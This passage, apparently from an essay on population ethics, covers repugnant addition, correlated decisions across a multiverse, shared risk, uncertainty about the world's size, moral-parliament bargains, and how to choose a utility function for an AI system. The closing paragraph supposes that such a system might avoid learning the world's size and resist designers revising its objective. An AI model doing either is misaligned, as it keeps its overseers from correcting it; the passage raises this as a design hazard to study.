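Average and variable value views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion when we compare whole worlds, but not when we compare additions to a large background population. Suppose 10^20 background lives have an average welfare of zero, and we can add either ten billion people at welfare 100 or a larger number at welfare 1. Total utilitarians prefer the larger group once it exceeds a trillion people, and average utilitarians prefer it once it exceeds a trillion by about ten thousand.

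Tarsney and Thomas call this implication Repugnant Addition. For any group of excellent lives, there is some background population to which it would be better to add a larger group of lives barely worth living instead.

A background population with a positive average leads to the opposite problem. If 10^20 lives average 50, each new person at −100 counts as a loss of 150, and each new person at 1 counts as a loss of 49. Adding 31 billion people whose lives are worth living is therefore worse than adding ten billion people in misery. Tarsney and Thomas call this Strong Sadistic Addition. It is more extreme than the Sadistic Conclusion because, however many miserable people one option adds, adding enough people with lives worth living can be worse.

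Additive views that rank all worlds by a sum of numbers must accept either the Repugnant Conclusion or a similar sadistic one, depending on whether their critical level is positive. Average and variable value views imply both conclusions, because their critical level changes with the background population. They can also favour adding bad lives over good ones when adding either would improve the world. If the background population's average welfare is −100, these views rank adding 200 people at −99 above adding one person at 99.

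The idea behind these results predates the theorems. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears 2021) traces it to Bill Anglin, who noticed in 1977 that average utilitarianism sometimes leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Tarsney and Thomas credit Carl Shulman with sketching an argument much like theirs in 2014, without the formal results.

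Budolfson and Spears had also examined choices that add people to an unaffected base population. They show that in these choices, average and variable value views have some repugnant implications that total utilitarianism avoids. For example, if the base population is miserable enough, these views can favour adding many people at welfare zero over adding fewer people with excellent lives. They also prove that a wide range of views, including average and variable value views, can favour adding people with terrible lives and enough people with barely good lives over adding only people with excellent lives.

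One could reply to Budolfson and Spears that the original conclusion is repugnant because nobody in the larger world has an excellent life, whereas with a background population some people may have one. But this defends average utilitarianism only in choices between whole worlds, and every real choice adds to a world in which many others have already lived.

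## Whether correlated decisions and correlated luck bring the curve back

Hubinger treats everything outside our universe as fixed when arguing that a large world makes a curved function locally straight. One reader objected that it may not be fixed, because someone who decides to create more happy lives here may in effect be deciding for everyone in the multiverse who is similar enough to reason the same way. The total would then change by far more than one world's contribution, perhaps by enough for the curve to matter.

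Luck raises a similar problem. If a single fact settles how a gamble turns out everywhere, all the worlds win or lose together.

### Deciding for others who think alike

Decision theorists disagree about whether one choice can stand for many. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* explains the dispute with a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each choose without communicating. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and anyone who defects gets $5. Whatever the others do, a player ends up $5 better off by defecting. But people who reason alike will probably choose alike, and each gets $38 if they all cooperate and $5 if they all defect.

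Causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes, so it recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory also considers what the choice indicates about other people's choices, so it recommends cooperating if the players are similar enough. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory also take this evidence into account. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favoured the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20% favoured the evidential one.

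Oesterheld applies the evidential reasoning to agents in distant parts of a multiverse. The agents need to share reasons for acting, but they need not be copies of each other. Someone who acts for a particular reason learns nothing about agents who don't care about that reason. An agent who already knows how the others chose also learns nothing more about them from its own choice. Nobody can observe choices in unreachable galaxies, so an agent's own choice still provides evidence about them.

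Most causal decision theorists treat distant lives as fixed, so for them the objection to Hubinger fails. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, however, a commitment made today causally affects every branch that later splits off from this one, so Oesterheld thinks even causal decision theorists have some reason to choose as if they were choosing for many lives.

### How many worlds move together

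Suppose there are M worlds with b flourishing lives each, and an agent's utility is the logarithm of the total. If every world makes the same choice and gains x lives, utility rises by

log(M(b+x)) − log(Mb) = log(1 + x/b)

M cancels out, so the curve is exactly what it would be if the agent's own world were the only one. If only k of the M worlds move together, the gain is

log(Mb + kx) − log(Mb) = log(1 + kx/(Mb))

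The table shows the utility of adding b lives and of adding 10b lives to each of these worlds. If utility were linear, adding 10b lives would be worth ten times as much as adding b.

| Share of worlds that move together (k/M) | Utility of adding b lives in each | Utility of adding 10b lives in each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.69 | 2.40 | 3.5 |
| One in ten | 0.095 | 0.69 | 7.3 |
| One in a hundred | 0.00995 | 0.095 | 9.6 |
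| One in a million | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 9.99996 |

The shape depends on the share of worlds, not on their number, so correlations can be very important without bringing back the curve. In one of Oesterheld's illustrations, 99.99% of agents are not correlated with us at all, and our cooperation makes each of the remaining agents 1% more likely to cooperate. If there are a billion of these, we can expect ten million more of them to cooperate, which Oesterheld considers a good reason for us to cooperate. But ten million is only a millionth of all the agents, the share shown in the last row of the table.

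Hubinger replies that the multiverse is too large, and the correlation between very different versions of Earth too weak, for the objection to change the conclusion much. The formula supports this if k/M is tiny.

Whether the correlated share of the total is tiny depends partly on what the agent values. If every flourishing life counts, most of the total may be in worlds where nobody faces a similar choice. But if the agent cares only about the descendants of people alive today, much of the total could be in quantum branches that separated recently, where near-copies of the agent are choosing for the same reasons. The share could then be close to one, and the curve would return almost in full.

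Some agents might also tend to do the opposite of what we do, which would reduce k. Oesterheld doubts there are many of them. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. Strong negative correlations therefore can't hold between every pair in a group of three or more, while strong positive ones can.

Even a small share of correlated worlds makes the line steeper. The agent in the earlier example, with 10^20 lives in the background, would break a minor promise only to create about 10^17 more. Suppose those background lives are spread over ten billion worlds, and the decision in one world in a hundred matches the agent's. Then about a billion new lives in each matching world are enough for the agent to break the promise, assuming it cares only about its own promise. Correlated decisions can therefore restore much of the weight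 that lives lose in a large world, while leaving the function nearly straight.

### When each world has its own luck

Now suppose each world can keep its b lives or take a gamble that leaves it with either 0.1b or 2b, with equal probability. The gamble averages 1.05b. In a single world, an agent with logarithmic utility would refuse, because it values the gamble only as much as a certain 0.45b.

If every world takes the gamble and each flips its own coin, the wins and losses largely cancel out. Logarithmic utility favours the gamble when there are at least ten worlds. With a million worlds, the total will almost certainly be within half a per cent of 1.05 million times b, so refusing would almost certainly give a smaller total.

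In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) uses this effect to argue that anyone who accepts evidential decision theory should in practice be risk-neutral in moral decisions. In one example, you can save one person for certain or take a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. If utility is the square root of the number saved, the certain option has a utility of 1 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.17. But if you are in effect making a thousand such choices, with independent outcomes, the gambles save about 1,027 people on average, and their expected utility is slightly higher than the utility of saving a thousand for certain.

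So correlated decisions can bring back diminishing returns for guaranteed gains without making the agent cautious about gambles, and may even make it less cautious than it would otherwise be.

Exponential utility functions are again an exception. Let utility be 1 − e^(−N/K), with K equal to b. In one world, the certain option leaves utility 0.37 short of its ceiling, while the gamble leaves it 0.52 short on average. With M independent worlds, these shortfalls become 0.37^M and 0.52^M, so the agent refuses the gamble however many worlds there are.

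Wilkinson accepts this exception for any finite number of agents but argues that it disappears if infinitely many choose together. If we compare worlds by the totals inside an expanding region, the option with the higher average is certain to pull ahead and stay ahead. No attitude to risk could then justify choosing the other option. The argument assumes that value adds up across distant places. It also allows luck to be correlated between worlds, but only if the correlation falls to zero with distance.

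### When one fact settles every gamble

Some connections don't fade. Suppose one coin settles the gamble for every world, so that the total becomes either 0.1Mb or 2Mb. The expected change in logarithmic utility is then

½ log 0.1 + ½ log 2 = −0.80

This is the same as for a single world, so the agent refuses. The next table shows how much expected utility an agent gains or loses by taking the gamble when M is large.

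| Who else takes the gamble | Each world has its own coin | One coin for all worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +0.05/M | +0.05/M |
| Everyone, whatever this agent does | +0.048/M | −4.25/M |
| Everyone if this agent does, otherwise nobody | +0.049 | −0.80 |

In the middle row, the agent controls only one world out of M, so it moves along a tiny and almost straight part of the curve. It still refuses the shared gamble because, as in Kosonen's example of Alice, it would gain when everyone else is doing well and lose when they are not. Here each life counts twenty times as much in the second case. Shared luck can therefore make an agent cautious even if its decision is not correlated with anyone else's.

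This is why another reader replied that Hubinger's argument supports linear returns only for gambles that come out differently in different quantum branches. Linear returns within each possible outcome aren't enough if the slope varies between outcomes.

The reply needs a further qualification, because a shared fact might affect only a small part of the total. Suppose a share s of the worlds take the gamble together on one coin, while the rest keep b lives each. Logarithmic utility favours the gamble if

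(1 − 0.9s)(1 + s) > 1

which is true whenever s is less than one ninth. Hubinger's point about the size of the multiverse therefore also applies to shared luck, as long as most lives don't depend on the shared fact.

But the agent has to be very confident that the share is small. Suppose it thinks that only one world in a million will gamble with it, but gives some probability to all of them doing so. It should refuse the shared gamble if that probability is more than about one in 16 million. A small expected correlation is not enough to make the function straight, because even a remote possibility that all the worlds take the shared gamble can be reason enough to refuse it.

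### Physical and logical uncertainty

Dai distinguishes between physical risks, which turn out differently in different quantum branches, and logical risks, which turn out the same way in all or nearly all of them. Suppose a powerful being offers the same choice in every branch that contains a version of you. It will destroy the universe either if the trillionth digits of pi and e are equal, or if a quantum device picks 0 as a random digit, and you choose which test it uses. If you don't know the digits, each option seems to carry a 10% risk. Dai prefers the quantum device, because some branches are sure to survive.

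Dai also asks how high the quantum risk could go before the two options were equally good. If 10^20 lives are at stake and N lives have utility log(1+N), the answer is 99%. The 1% of branches that are certain to survive would preserve 10^18 lives, and the logarithm of 10^18 is 90% of the logarithm of 10^20. Someone who prefers the quantum device but would not accept a risk anywhere near 99% has a reason to reject this function.

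The preference also depends on how much of the total is at risk. If the branches that contain a version of you hold only a millionth of all flourishing lives, an agent with logarithmic utility is almost indifferent between the two options at 10% each.

Real risks are harder to classify as logical or physical. Dai counts the possibility that dangerous synthetic biology is easy as a logical risk, and an asteroid strike as a physical one. A reader pointed out that an asteroid on course to hit Earth would probably do so in nearly every branch. Dai replied that branches containing a version of you come in bundles with different histories. The asteroids are in the same places within a bundle but not across bundles, so a strike would wipe out humanity in only a small fraction of the branches. Whether to take a gamble like the one with 0.1b and 2b then depends on the number of independent bundles.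 Ten equal bundles would be enough for logarithmic utility to favour taking it.

### Other reasons to fear shared risks

Someone can dislike shared risks without valuing each additional life less than the last. One of Dai's readers imagined two koalas in separate rooms and asked why it would be better for one to die for certain than for both to die with a probability of one half. If each koala's welfare counts equally, it wouldn't be. The reader then imagined two rooms full of animals with a door between them. If the animals in one room die, those in the other can repopulate it, so losing one room for certain is better than an even chance of losing both. This is induced curvature, because the advantage comes from the survivors' ability to repopulate the empty room.

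Dai thinks survivors from different branches might one day escape into a larger universe and have to divide it between them. If some branches were lost, survivors from the others would get larger shares, so an agent with a linear valuation could prefer physical risks too.

Another explanation is evolutionary. *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (Robson 1996) showed that natural selection in a changing environment favours individuals who are less averse to independent risks than to risks that affect everyone at once. Robson and Orr (2021) use a model of this kind to help explain why people invest less in the stock market than we would expect from their caution in other settings.

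In *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025) calculate the size of the effect for a gene that influences how its carriers respond to danger. Independent deaths average out, so they reduce the gene's growth rate in proportion to the number of deaths. A catastrophe that kills a fraction p of the carriers multiplies the number of carriers by 1 − p, so the logarithm of that number falls by −log(1 − p). A catastrophe that kills 60% of carriers once every 20 years on average has an average death rate of 3% a year, but it slows the gene's growth as much as independent deaths at about 4.6% a year.

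McNamara and colleagues also consider a population whose members travel either in separate cars or together on one plane. If flying is ten times as safe, selection favours individuals who fly on 90% of their journeys and drive on the rest, even though each would be more likely to survive by always flying. The logarithm comes from how populations multiply over generations and doesn't require assuming that additional lives are worth less. If people's fear of shared disasters evolved this way, it is only weak evidence that they value additional lives less as the total grows.

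## Choosing when the size of the world is uncertain

Even if a utility function is almost straight in every world an agent thinks possible, its slope may differ from one world to another. The slope doesn't matter to an agent that knows how many people exist and is gambling only with lives. But an agent that is unsure how many people exist has to compare a life added to a small world with a life added to a large one, so it can choose differently from an agent with an additive view.

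### Two possible worlds

Suppose the background population is either 10^12 or 10^20 lives, with equal probability. Option A adds a million lives if the world is small and none if it is large. Option B adds a billion lives if the world is large and none if it is small.

With linear utility, A is worth 500,000 lives in expectation and B is worth 500 million, so B is better by a factor of 1,000. With logarithmic utility, A adds ½ × log(1 + 10^6/10^12), or about 5 × 10^-7, and B adds ½ × log(1 + 10^9/10^20), or about 5 × 10^-12, so A is better by a factor of 100,000.

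The ranking changes because the logarithm is 10^8 times as steep in the small world as in the large one. Curvature within each world has almost no effect. Over the million lives that A might add, the logarithm departs from a straight line by less than one part in a million, and over B's billion lives in the large world it departs by even less.

In general, suppose an option adds xᵢ lives in world i, which has probability pᵢ and a background of Bᵢ lives. If each xᵢ is small enough for the curve to look straight, the option's expected gain in utility is about

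Σ pᵢ U'(Bᵢ) xᵢ

Each world counts in proportion to its probability times the marginal value of a life there. On an additive view, marginal value is the same in every world, so only the probabilities matter. With a logarithmic utility function, marginal value is 1 divided by the existing population, so the agent maximises the expected percentage increase in population. B would have to add 10^14 lives to match A.

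B adds a thousand times as many lives as A, so A is better if the function is more than a thousand times as steep in the small world as in the large one.

| Utility function | Slope in the small world ÷ slope in the large world | Better option | Better by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (linear) | 1 | B | 1,000 |
| √N | 10^4 | A | 10 |
| log N | 10^8 | A | 10^5 |
| N/(N+K), with K = 10^10 | About 10^16 | A | About 10^13 |

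For the exponential function with the same K, the ratio of the slopes has more than four billion digits. An agent with this utility function would act as if the world were small unless it was almost unimaginably confident that the world was not.

Uncertainty about size has this effect only if the options' results depend on the size of the world. Suppose one plan would add a million lives in either world, and another has a 60% chance of adding two million in either world. An agent with logarithmic utility prefers the second plan, as a total utilitarian would, because the slopes affect both plans equally. Hubinger's conclusion therefore holds for many ordinary choices even if we don't know how large the world is.

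Some facts affect both the size of the world and the success of our plans. If life starts easily, for example, there may be far more people elsewhere, and our descendants may find that others have already settled nearby galaxies. So a plan to settle those galaxies would work best if few people live elsewhere. Compared with a total utilitarian, an agent with logarithmic utility would value this plan more highly relative to plans that work equally well however many people live elsewhere.

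### Average utilitarians and small worlds

Average utilitarians also give more weight to small worlds, because each extra unit of welfare raises the average by 1/N in a world of N people. In each of the two worlds above, they would nearly agree with a critical-level view. But if the background average is zero in both worlds and the new lives are equally good, they prefer A by a factor of about 100,000, while the critical-level view prefers B. Tarsney and Thomas prove their convergence results for a given type of background population and leave uncertainty about the background for future research.

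Tarsney (2021) shows in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* how strong this effect can be. Suppose an average utilitarian thinks there is a 99% chance that 10^50 individuals will ever live and a 1% chance that only 10^20 will. The same improvement in welfare raises the average 10^30 times as much in the smaller world. After adjusting for the probabilities, the smaller world counts about 10^28 times as much, so this person should plan almost entirely for a future they consider very unlikely. Tarsney adds that people today might be able to do much more good if the future is large, and might also influence how large it becomes.

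The smallest possible world contains only one person. Solipsism is the hypothesis that you are that person and everyone else is a figment of your imagination. Tarsney thinks it would be unreasonable to give this a probability below one in a billion. We should think there is at least a 10% chance that our ordinary picture of reality is fundamentally wrong, and should give at least a tenth of that to alternatives people have already thought of. Solipsism does not seem vastly less likely than the other known alternatives, and there don't seem to be thousands of them.

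In Tarsney's example, Ava is an average utilitarian who gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion and otherwise believes that 10^18 individuals exist. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. If the others are real, helping them raises the average by 10^-12. If solipsism is true, taking the unit for herself raises the average by 1, which is worth 10^-9 in expectation. The selfish option is therefore about a thousand times better by her standards.

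Variable value views can reduce the problem because they resemble total utilitarianism in small populations. In another of Tarsney's examples, someone holds a view on which the value of extra people levels off at around a billion, and believes that 10^22 individuals exist unless solipsism is true. This person should still give their own interests at least 10,000 times as much weight as anyone else's.

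Giving more weight to small worlds can also go against the interests of everyone a choice affects. *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (Gustafsson and Spears, 2023) shows this for maximising expected average welfare. Suppose ten people exist if a coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and Alice exists either way. An option would lower her welfare by 1 on heads and raise it by 2 on tails, without affecting anyone else. Her expected welfare rises by 0.5, but expected average welfare falls by 0.049, because her loss comes in the smaller world.

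Average utilitarians could instead divide expected total welfare by expected population size, as Thomas has suggested. An extra unit of welfare for an existing person would then count equally in small and large worlds. But Tarsney points out that this rule can favour an option that has a lower average whatever happens. Suppose one option produces one person at welfare 10 on heads and nine people at 20 on tails, while another produces nine people at 11 on heads and one person at 21 on tails. The second option has the higher average on either result, but the rule scores it at 12 and the first option at 19.

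### Whether our existence is evidence of a large world

*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes changing the probabilities instead. It uses the Self-Indication Assumption, under which you reason as if you were randomly selected from all possible people. Suppose God flips a fair coin and creates one civilisation on heads, or 99 of the same size on tails. Under this assumption, you should be 99% confident in tails, because 99 of the 100 possible civilisations exist only on tails.

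The assumption multiplies the odds of each world by its population. Average utilitarians divide the value of each extra unit of welfare by the population, so the two effects cancel. Ava's credence in solipsism would fall from one in a billion to about one in 10^27, and she would help the others.

If the equal probabilities in the two-world example did not yet take this evidence into account, adjusting for it would make the large world about 10^8 times as likely as the small one. An agent with logarithmic utility would then prefer option B by a factor of about 1,000, as a linear agent did before the adjustment. But a linear agent who made the same adjustment would prefer B by a factor of 10^11, so the two would still disagree about how much weight to give the large world. For an agent with utility N/(N+K), marginal value falls with roughly the square of the population, so the adjustment cancels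 only part of the effect, and the agent would still prefer option A by a factor of about 100,000.

Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher illustrates one difficulty with the assumption. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times as likely. A reader of the post also showed that if we initially gave any chance to there being infinitely many people, the assumption would make us certain of it. Average utilitarians could then have almost no effect on the average.

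Another reader pointed out that the problem returns if we have any doubt about the assumption. If Ava gives a 1% probability to the view that her existence is not evidence of a larger world, her credence in solipsism can't fall below about 10^-11. The selfish option is then still about ten times better.

### The deal between Tom and Eve

So far, the size of the world has meant the number of people we can't affect. It can also mean the amount of good we could do. A larger reachable universe could hold more lives, so someone with a linear valuation has more at stake if the universe is large.

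Wei Dai used this kind of uncertainty to raise a puzzle about promises we might have made before learning how large the universe is. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, and therefore possibly an unlimited number of lives. Dai's best guess in 2014 was that it could support only about 10^120 operations before conditions made life impossible.

Dai imagined two people who, a few years earlier, had thought it equally likely that the universe could support 10^120 operations or at least 3^^^3. Two or more arrows denote repeated powers. 3^^3 means 3^(3^3), about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of powers containing that many 3s. A tower of four 3s is already far larger than 10^120.

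Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about her own near future. They could have agreed that Tom would give Eve his entire $1 million if the universe turned out to be small, and that Eve would give Tom $100,000 if it turned out to be large. Eve gains $450,000 on average. Tom also gains if a dollar can do more than ten times as much good in the large universe. He thinks it can, because he would spend the money on making it more likely that the future goes well.

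Tom's willingness to make the deal depends on the shape of his valuation. Suppose the universe can hold s lives, and his donations increase the share f of that capacity that flourishing people fill. If nobody lives elsewhere, the value of a slightly larger share is proportional to

s × U'(sf)

On a linear view, this grows in proportion to s. With logarithmic utility it is 1/f, which doesn't depend on the size of the universe, so Tom would have no reason to prefer money in the large universe. With N/(N+K), it falls as s grows if sf is already well above K, so Tom would prefer to have more money if the universe is small.

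### A parliament of moral theories

Most people, unlike Tom and Eve, are uncertain which moral theory is right. Bostrom and Ord proposed handling this uncertainty by imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide.

Dai realised that the delegates could make deals like the one between Tom and Eve. Delegates who care most about using the universe's resources to create good lives would give up votes in small universes for more votes in large ones. If our universe is small, those delegates have now lost their influence, and the person should hardly care about wasting its resources. Dai still seemed to care, and wondered whether to act as if the delegates had made the deal.

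The Nash solution, a standard economic model of bargaining, shows how complete such a trade can be. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains relative to no agreement. Suppose control of a small universe is worth 1 and control of a large one is worth 1,000 under a total utilitarian theory, while control of either is worth 1 under an egoist theory. The universe is equally likely to be small or large, and without an agreement the outcome is worth 0 under both theories.

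| How the theories bargain | Share of small universe for the total theory | Share of large universe for the total theory | Expected value to the total theory | Expected value to the egoist theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each universe | Half | Half | 250.25 | 0.5 |
| For both universes together | None | All | 500 | 0.5 |

Bargaining for both possible sizes of the universe together almost doubles the value according to the total theory, without reducing the value according to the egoist theory. But under this bargain, the total theory has no influence if the universe is small.

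Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply a version of the Nash solution to conflicts between moral theories. It does many of the things they hoped for, but so does a version of a rival method, which puts the theories' valuations on a common scale, weights each by its theory's probability and adds them up. They leave open which is better.

### Objections to the deal

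One of Dai's readers argued that if the delegates can make binding deals, they could agree on a single goal to follow from then on. The reader said this goal should respond to later discoveries, so an agreement to shift resources depending on what people learn would be better than one that permanently moved votes. Another reader replied that both sides want to move votes in this case. Eve's delegates always want Tom's to have less power, and Tom's delegates will accept less power in a small universe in exchange for more in a large one.

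Another response is that the parliament is a bad model of how people think or should think. Dai agreed that the puzzle was a reason to doubt the model, but thought that rival models faced a similar problem. Without trades between their moral theories, a person may choose an option even though another is at least as good according to every theory and better according to some. Allowing trades avoids this, but can lead to the conclusion that Dai found hard to accept.

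It is also hard to decide when the parliament should meet. If it makes one decision at a time, it misses trades between present and future decisions that are better according to every theory. A single plan for all time would have to cover every discovery the person might make, including changes of mind about ethics. The reader who raised this problem thought a single plan was probably better, but acknowledged that it would be even harder to apply.

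The deal may also be impossible to keep. One reader suggested that people in a large universe might not be able to devote themselves much more to the long-term future, because severe personal sacrifices can make them less productive. If one side could not have paid, the other owes nothing. (This objection is weaker for money, which Eve could hand over without any change in her character.)

The same reader doubted that we need imaginary deals. Suppose someone is unsure how large the universe is and divides their donations equally between present needs and the distant future. They should give more to the distant future if they learn that the universe is large, and less if they learn that it is small. This gives a similar result without deals, but it assumes that the person can compare the value of the two causes directly. In a parliament with fixed seats and no trading between universes, Tom's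 delegates would keep their votes after learning that the universe is small and still use them to promote the long-term future.

Some readers questioned whether the universe is small. One thought it was almost certainly infinite, and that even a small chance of infinite computation makes the expected amount infinite. But an infinite universe might not give us infinite resources, because cosmic expansion puts most galaxies out of reach. Tarsney and Thomas cite estimates that we could in principle reach about 20 billion of the roughly 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe. Another reader objected that if we must assign some probability to every infinite possibility, any action might produce infinite good or infinite harm, which leaves its expected value undefined.

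### How much more a larger universe matters

In *Beyond astronomical waste*, Dai (2018) acknowledged that total utilitarians might reject the argument from the deal. In the discussion that followed, one reader doubted that the value of a larger universe would keep growing in proportion to numbers like 3^^^3. If some measure weights observers across all possible universes, our universe may already have far more than 1/3^^^3 of the total weight, which would limit how much more other universes could be worth.

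Dai replied by dividing total utilitarianism into bounded and unbounded versions, counting views that use a measure as bounded. It is unclear how an unbounded version could work formally, but if one does, it would probably favour trying to influence larger universes. On a bounded version, larger universes could still offer several orders of magnitude more value than ours, unless the bound is particularly low.

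Dai thought that, for views that use a measure, the density of valuable things matters more than size. If our universe can support only 10^120 operations, more than 99% of it may remain without anything valuable under many plausible ways of spreading weight across space and time. A universe with richer resources could have valuable things in a much larger share of its weight.

Another commenter thought the difference would be smaller. They found it odd to put a ceiling on the number of people, and doubted that this was the main reason anyone cared about wasting the universe's resources. They also saw no reason for a measure to give larger universes most of the weight. A broad mixture of measures would include some that don't assign weight by physical location, and these would matter most in a sparse universe like ours. Dai preferred to give each measure its own delegates instead of combining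 the measures into one.

To make the disagreement clearer, Dai imagined that our universe was equally likely to support 10^120 or 10^(10^120) operations. Dai thought that more than 80% of the delegates who care about wasted resources would consider the larger universe at least 100 times as valuable. The other commenter would have said 50% or 60%.

These estimates are fairly close, but their implications depend on how we combine the delegates' views. Suppose some delegates think the larger universe is 100 times as valuable as the smaller one, and the rest think the two are equally valuable. We could set the value of the smaller universe at 1 for every delegate and average their values for the larger one, or set the larger one at 1 and average their values for the smaller.

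| Delegates who value the larger universe 100 times as much | Ratio if the smaller universe is worth 1 to everyone | Ratio if the larger universe is worth 1 to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 60 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 51 | 2.0 |

This is a version of the two-envelope problem, in which the result of averaging ratios depends on which quantity we use as the unit. The commenter raised it as an objection to Dai's larger estimates, arguing that someone who gives a 10% probability to the two universes being equally valuable should not end up with a ratio of 100. The commenter later used a ratio of five as an example, and Dai did not see where it came from. The second method gives about that ratio for Dai's estimate of 80%.

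Another reader thought we should put each theory on its own scale before combining them. Otherwise a theory that multiplies total welfare by an exponential function of population would eventually outweigh all the others, however unlikely it was. The reader's method divides each theory's values by the highest expected value we could achieve, according to that theory, if we followed it alone. Dai had also assumed that theories need separate scales.

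This method gives the same division in the Nash example without bargaining. The total theory's maximum expected value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1,000 = 500.5, and the small universe contributes only about 0.1% of that. Each universe contributes half of the egoist theory's maximum. If the theories are equally likely, the combined value is highest when the egoist theory controls the small universe and the total theory controls the large one.

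The result changes if we set the scales after learning that the universe is small. Controlling the whole universe is then the best achievable outcome under either theory, so the two have equal stakes and the other theory no longer has to take precedence over the total theory. Whether a small universe should make someone care less about wasting its resources therefore depends on whether they set the scales using their current beliefs or their beliefs before they learned its size.

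## Writing an objective for a world of unknown size

People can revise their values when they learn how large the universe is, but an AI system may keep maximising the objective it was given, whatever it later discovers. Whoever writes that objective has to choose a function before anyone knows the universe's size. Forethought concedes in *Risk-Averse AIs* that training methods are too imprecise to give a system an exact utility function. But developers can still aim for one, so it matters which one they choose.

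### Four choices

A designer has to choose what the objective counts, the domain over which to total it, the shape of the utility curve, and the scale at which the curve bends.

The quantity could be resources, lives, types of life, or a share of some total. Resources are the easiest to measure, but a curve over resources also limits what the system can value as an end. Suppose a system values paperclips linearly, can turn each unit of resources into one paperclip, and knows this. If it is minimally rational, it will be risk-neutral about resources. Forethought infers that training it to be cautious with resources would probably change what it values or how it values it. Otherwise, the training would have to make the system irrational or mistaken about what resources can do, which would hurt its performance elsewhere in training.

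A system's choices depend on how many lives exist if its objective counts lives, and on which types already exist if it counts types. Shares don't grow with the size of the world, but objectives based on them can set agents against each other. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of people who each want to be richer than as many others as possible. Any one of them would be fully satisfied by becoming the richest person in the world, but no amount of wealth could satisfy them all.

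The domain could be the system's own bank account, the difference the system makes, the region it can reach, or everything that exists. Choosing the scale gets harder as the domain gets wider.

### An objective with a fixed scale

Suppose a designer wants a system to create flourishing lives without taking reckless gambles, and gives it the utility function

U = 1 − e^(−N/K), with K = 10^12

Here N is the number of flourishing lives in the whole of reality. The designer believes that N is about ten billion, so K seems large enough for additional lives to still add substantial value. The marginal value of a life, as a fraction of its value in an empty world, is e^(−N/K).

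| Flourishing lives that already exist | Marginal value of one more, compared with an empty world |
|---|---|
| 10^10 | 0.99 |
| 10^11 | 0.90 |
| 10^12 | 0.37 |
| 10^13 | 0.00005 |
| 10^14 | 4 × 10^-44 |

The designer could easily be wrong by enough to reach the last row, even without life on other planets. A system that counted past mammals as well as living people would get a total above 10^17.

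The low marginal value would do no harm if the system only had to choose between gambles with lives, since a known background doesn't change how an exponential function ranks them. Forethought also points out that a system need not try less hard as its marginal utility falls. Rich people work less hard for an extra dollar because they also care about the effort, and developers could try to train a system not to care about effort.

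But most designers will want a system to weigh lives against the resources it uses. Suppose this system also loses 10^-15 of utility for every kilowatt-hour of electricity it uses. If ten billion lives exist, it will use as much as 990 kilowatt-hours to create another. If 10^14 exist, it won't use one joule to prevent the loss of half of them, nor will it use as much as the kinetic energy of a single air molecule at room temperature to create any number of new ones.

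Rounding could then also stop the system from distinguishing between gambles. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so a program would calculate U as exactly 1 for every total above about 4 × 10^13 and rank all gambles between such totals equally. If the system is unsure about N, it will act almost entirely as if the world were small, because the function is steep only in a small world.

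A much larger K would keep the curve steep but also straighten it. With K at 10^16, the system would take many of the gambles the designer wanted it to refuse.

### Three repairs

The designer could count only the difference the system makes, let K grow with the estimated size of the world, or drop the curve and describe the costs directly. To compare these options, suppose the system can either create a trillion lives for certain or take a 60% chance of creating three trillion, at the same cost. The second column of the table shows the value of one more life if 100 trillion already exist, relative to its value if ten billion do.

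| Objective | Value of a further life | Choice if 10^10 lives exist | Choice if 10^14 lives exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed K of 10^12 | 4 × 10^-44 | Certain trillion | Certain trillion |
| Difference made, with K at 10^12 | 1 | Certain trillion | Certain trillion |
| K at 100 times the estimated background | 1/10,000 | Certain trillion | Gamble |
| Linear, with costs | 1 | Gamble | Gamble |

Counting only the difference the system makes looks best in the table, because the system stays cautious and still gives weight to lives in a large world. But the designer has to define what would have happened without the system, which may be as hard to estimate as N. The designer also has to decide when the count restarts. If it restarts with every decision, the value of a plan depends on how the system divides it, as with Carl's grants. If it never restarts, the system becomes indifferent to further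 lives once it has created enough of them.

Two systems with this objective can also work against each other. Each would rather create ten lives itself than step aside and let the other create eleven. This is one way restricted domains can cause conflict between agents with the same values.

Letting K grow avoids the worst of the indifference. A life in the larger world still loses 99.99% of its value, but that is small compared with the loss under the fixed scale. However, distant lives can then affect choices between gambles. In the table, discovering them reverses the system's choice, although it changes neither option.

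A system that judges outcomes by its own later estimate of the world's size would also have a reason to avoid learning how large the world is. Suppose 10^14 lives exist. If the system estimates this correctly, K is 10^16 and its utility is about 0.01. If it still estimates only ten billion, K is 10^12 and its utility is almost 1. The designers could revise K themselves instead, but a system that judged the revision by its existing utility function might resist it.

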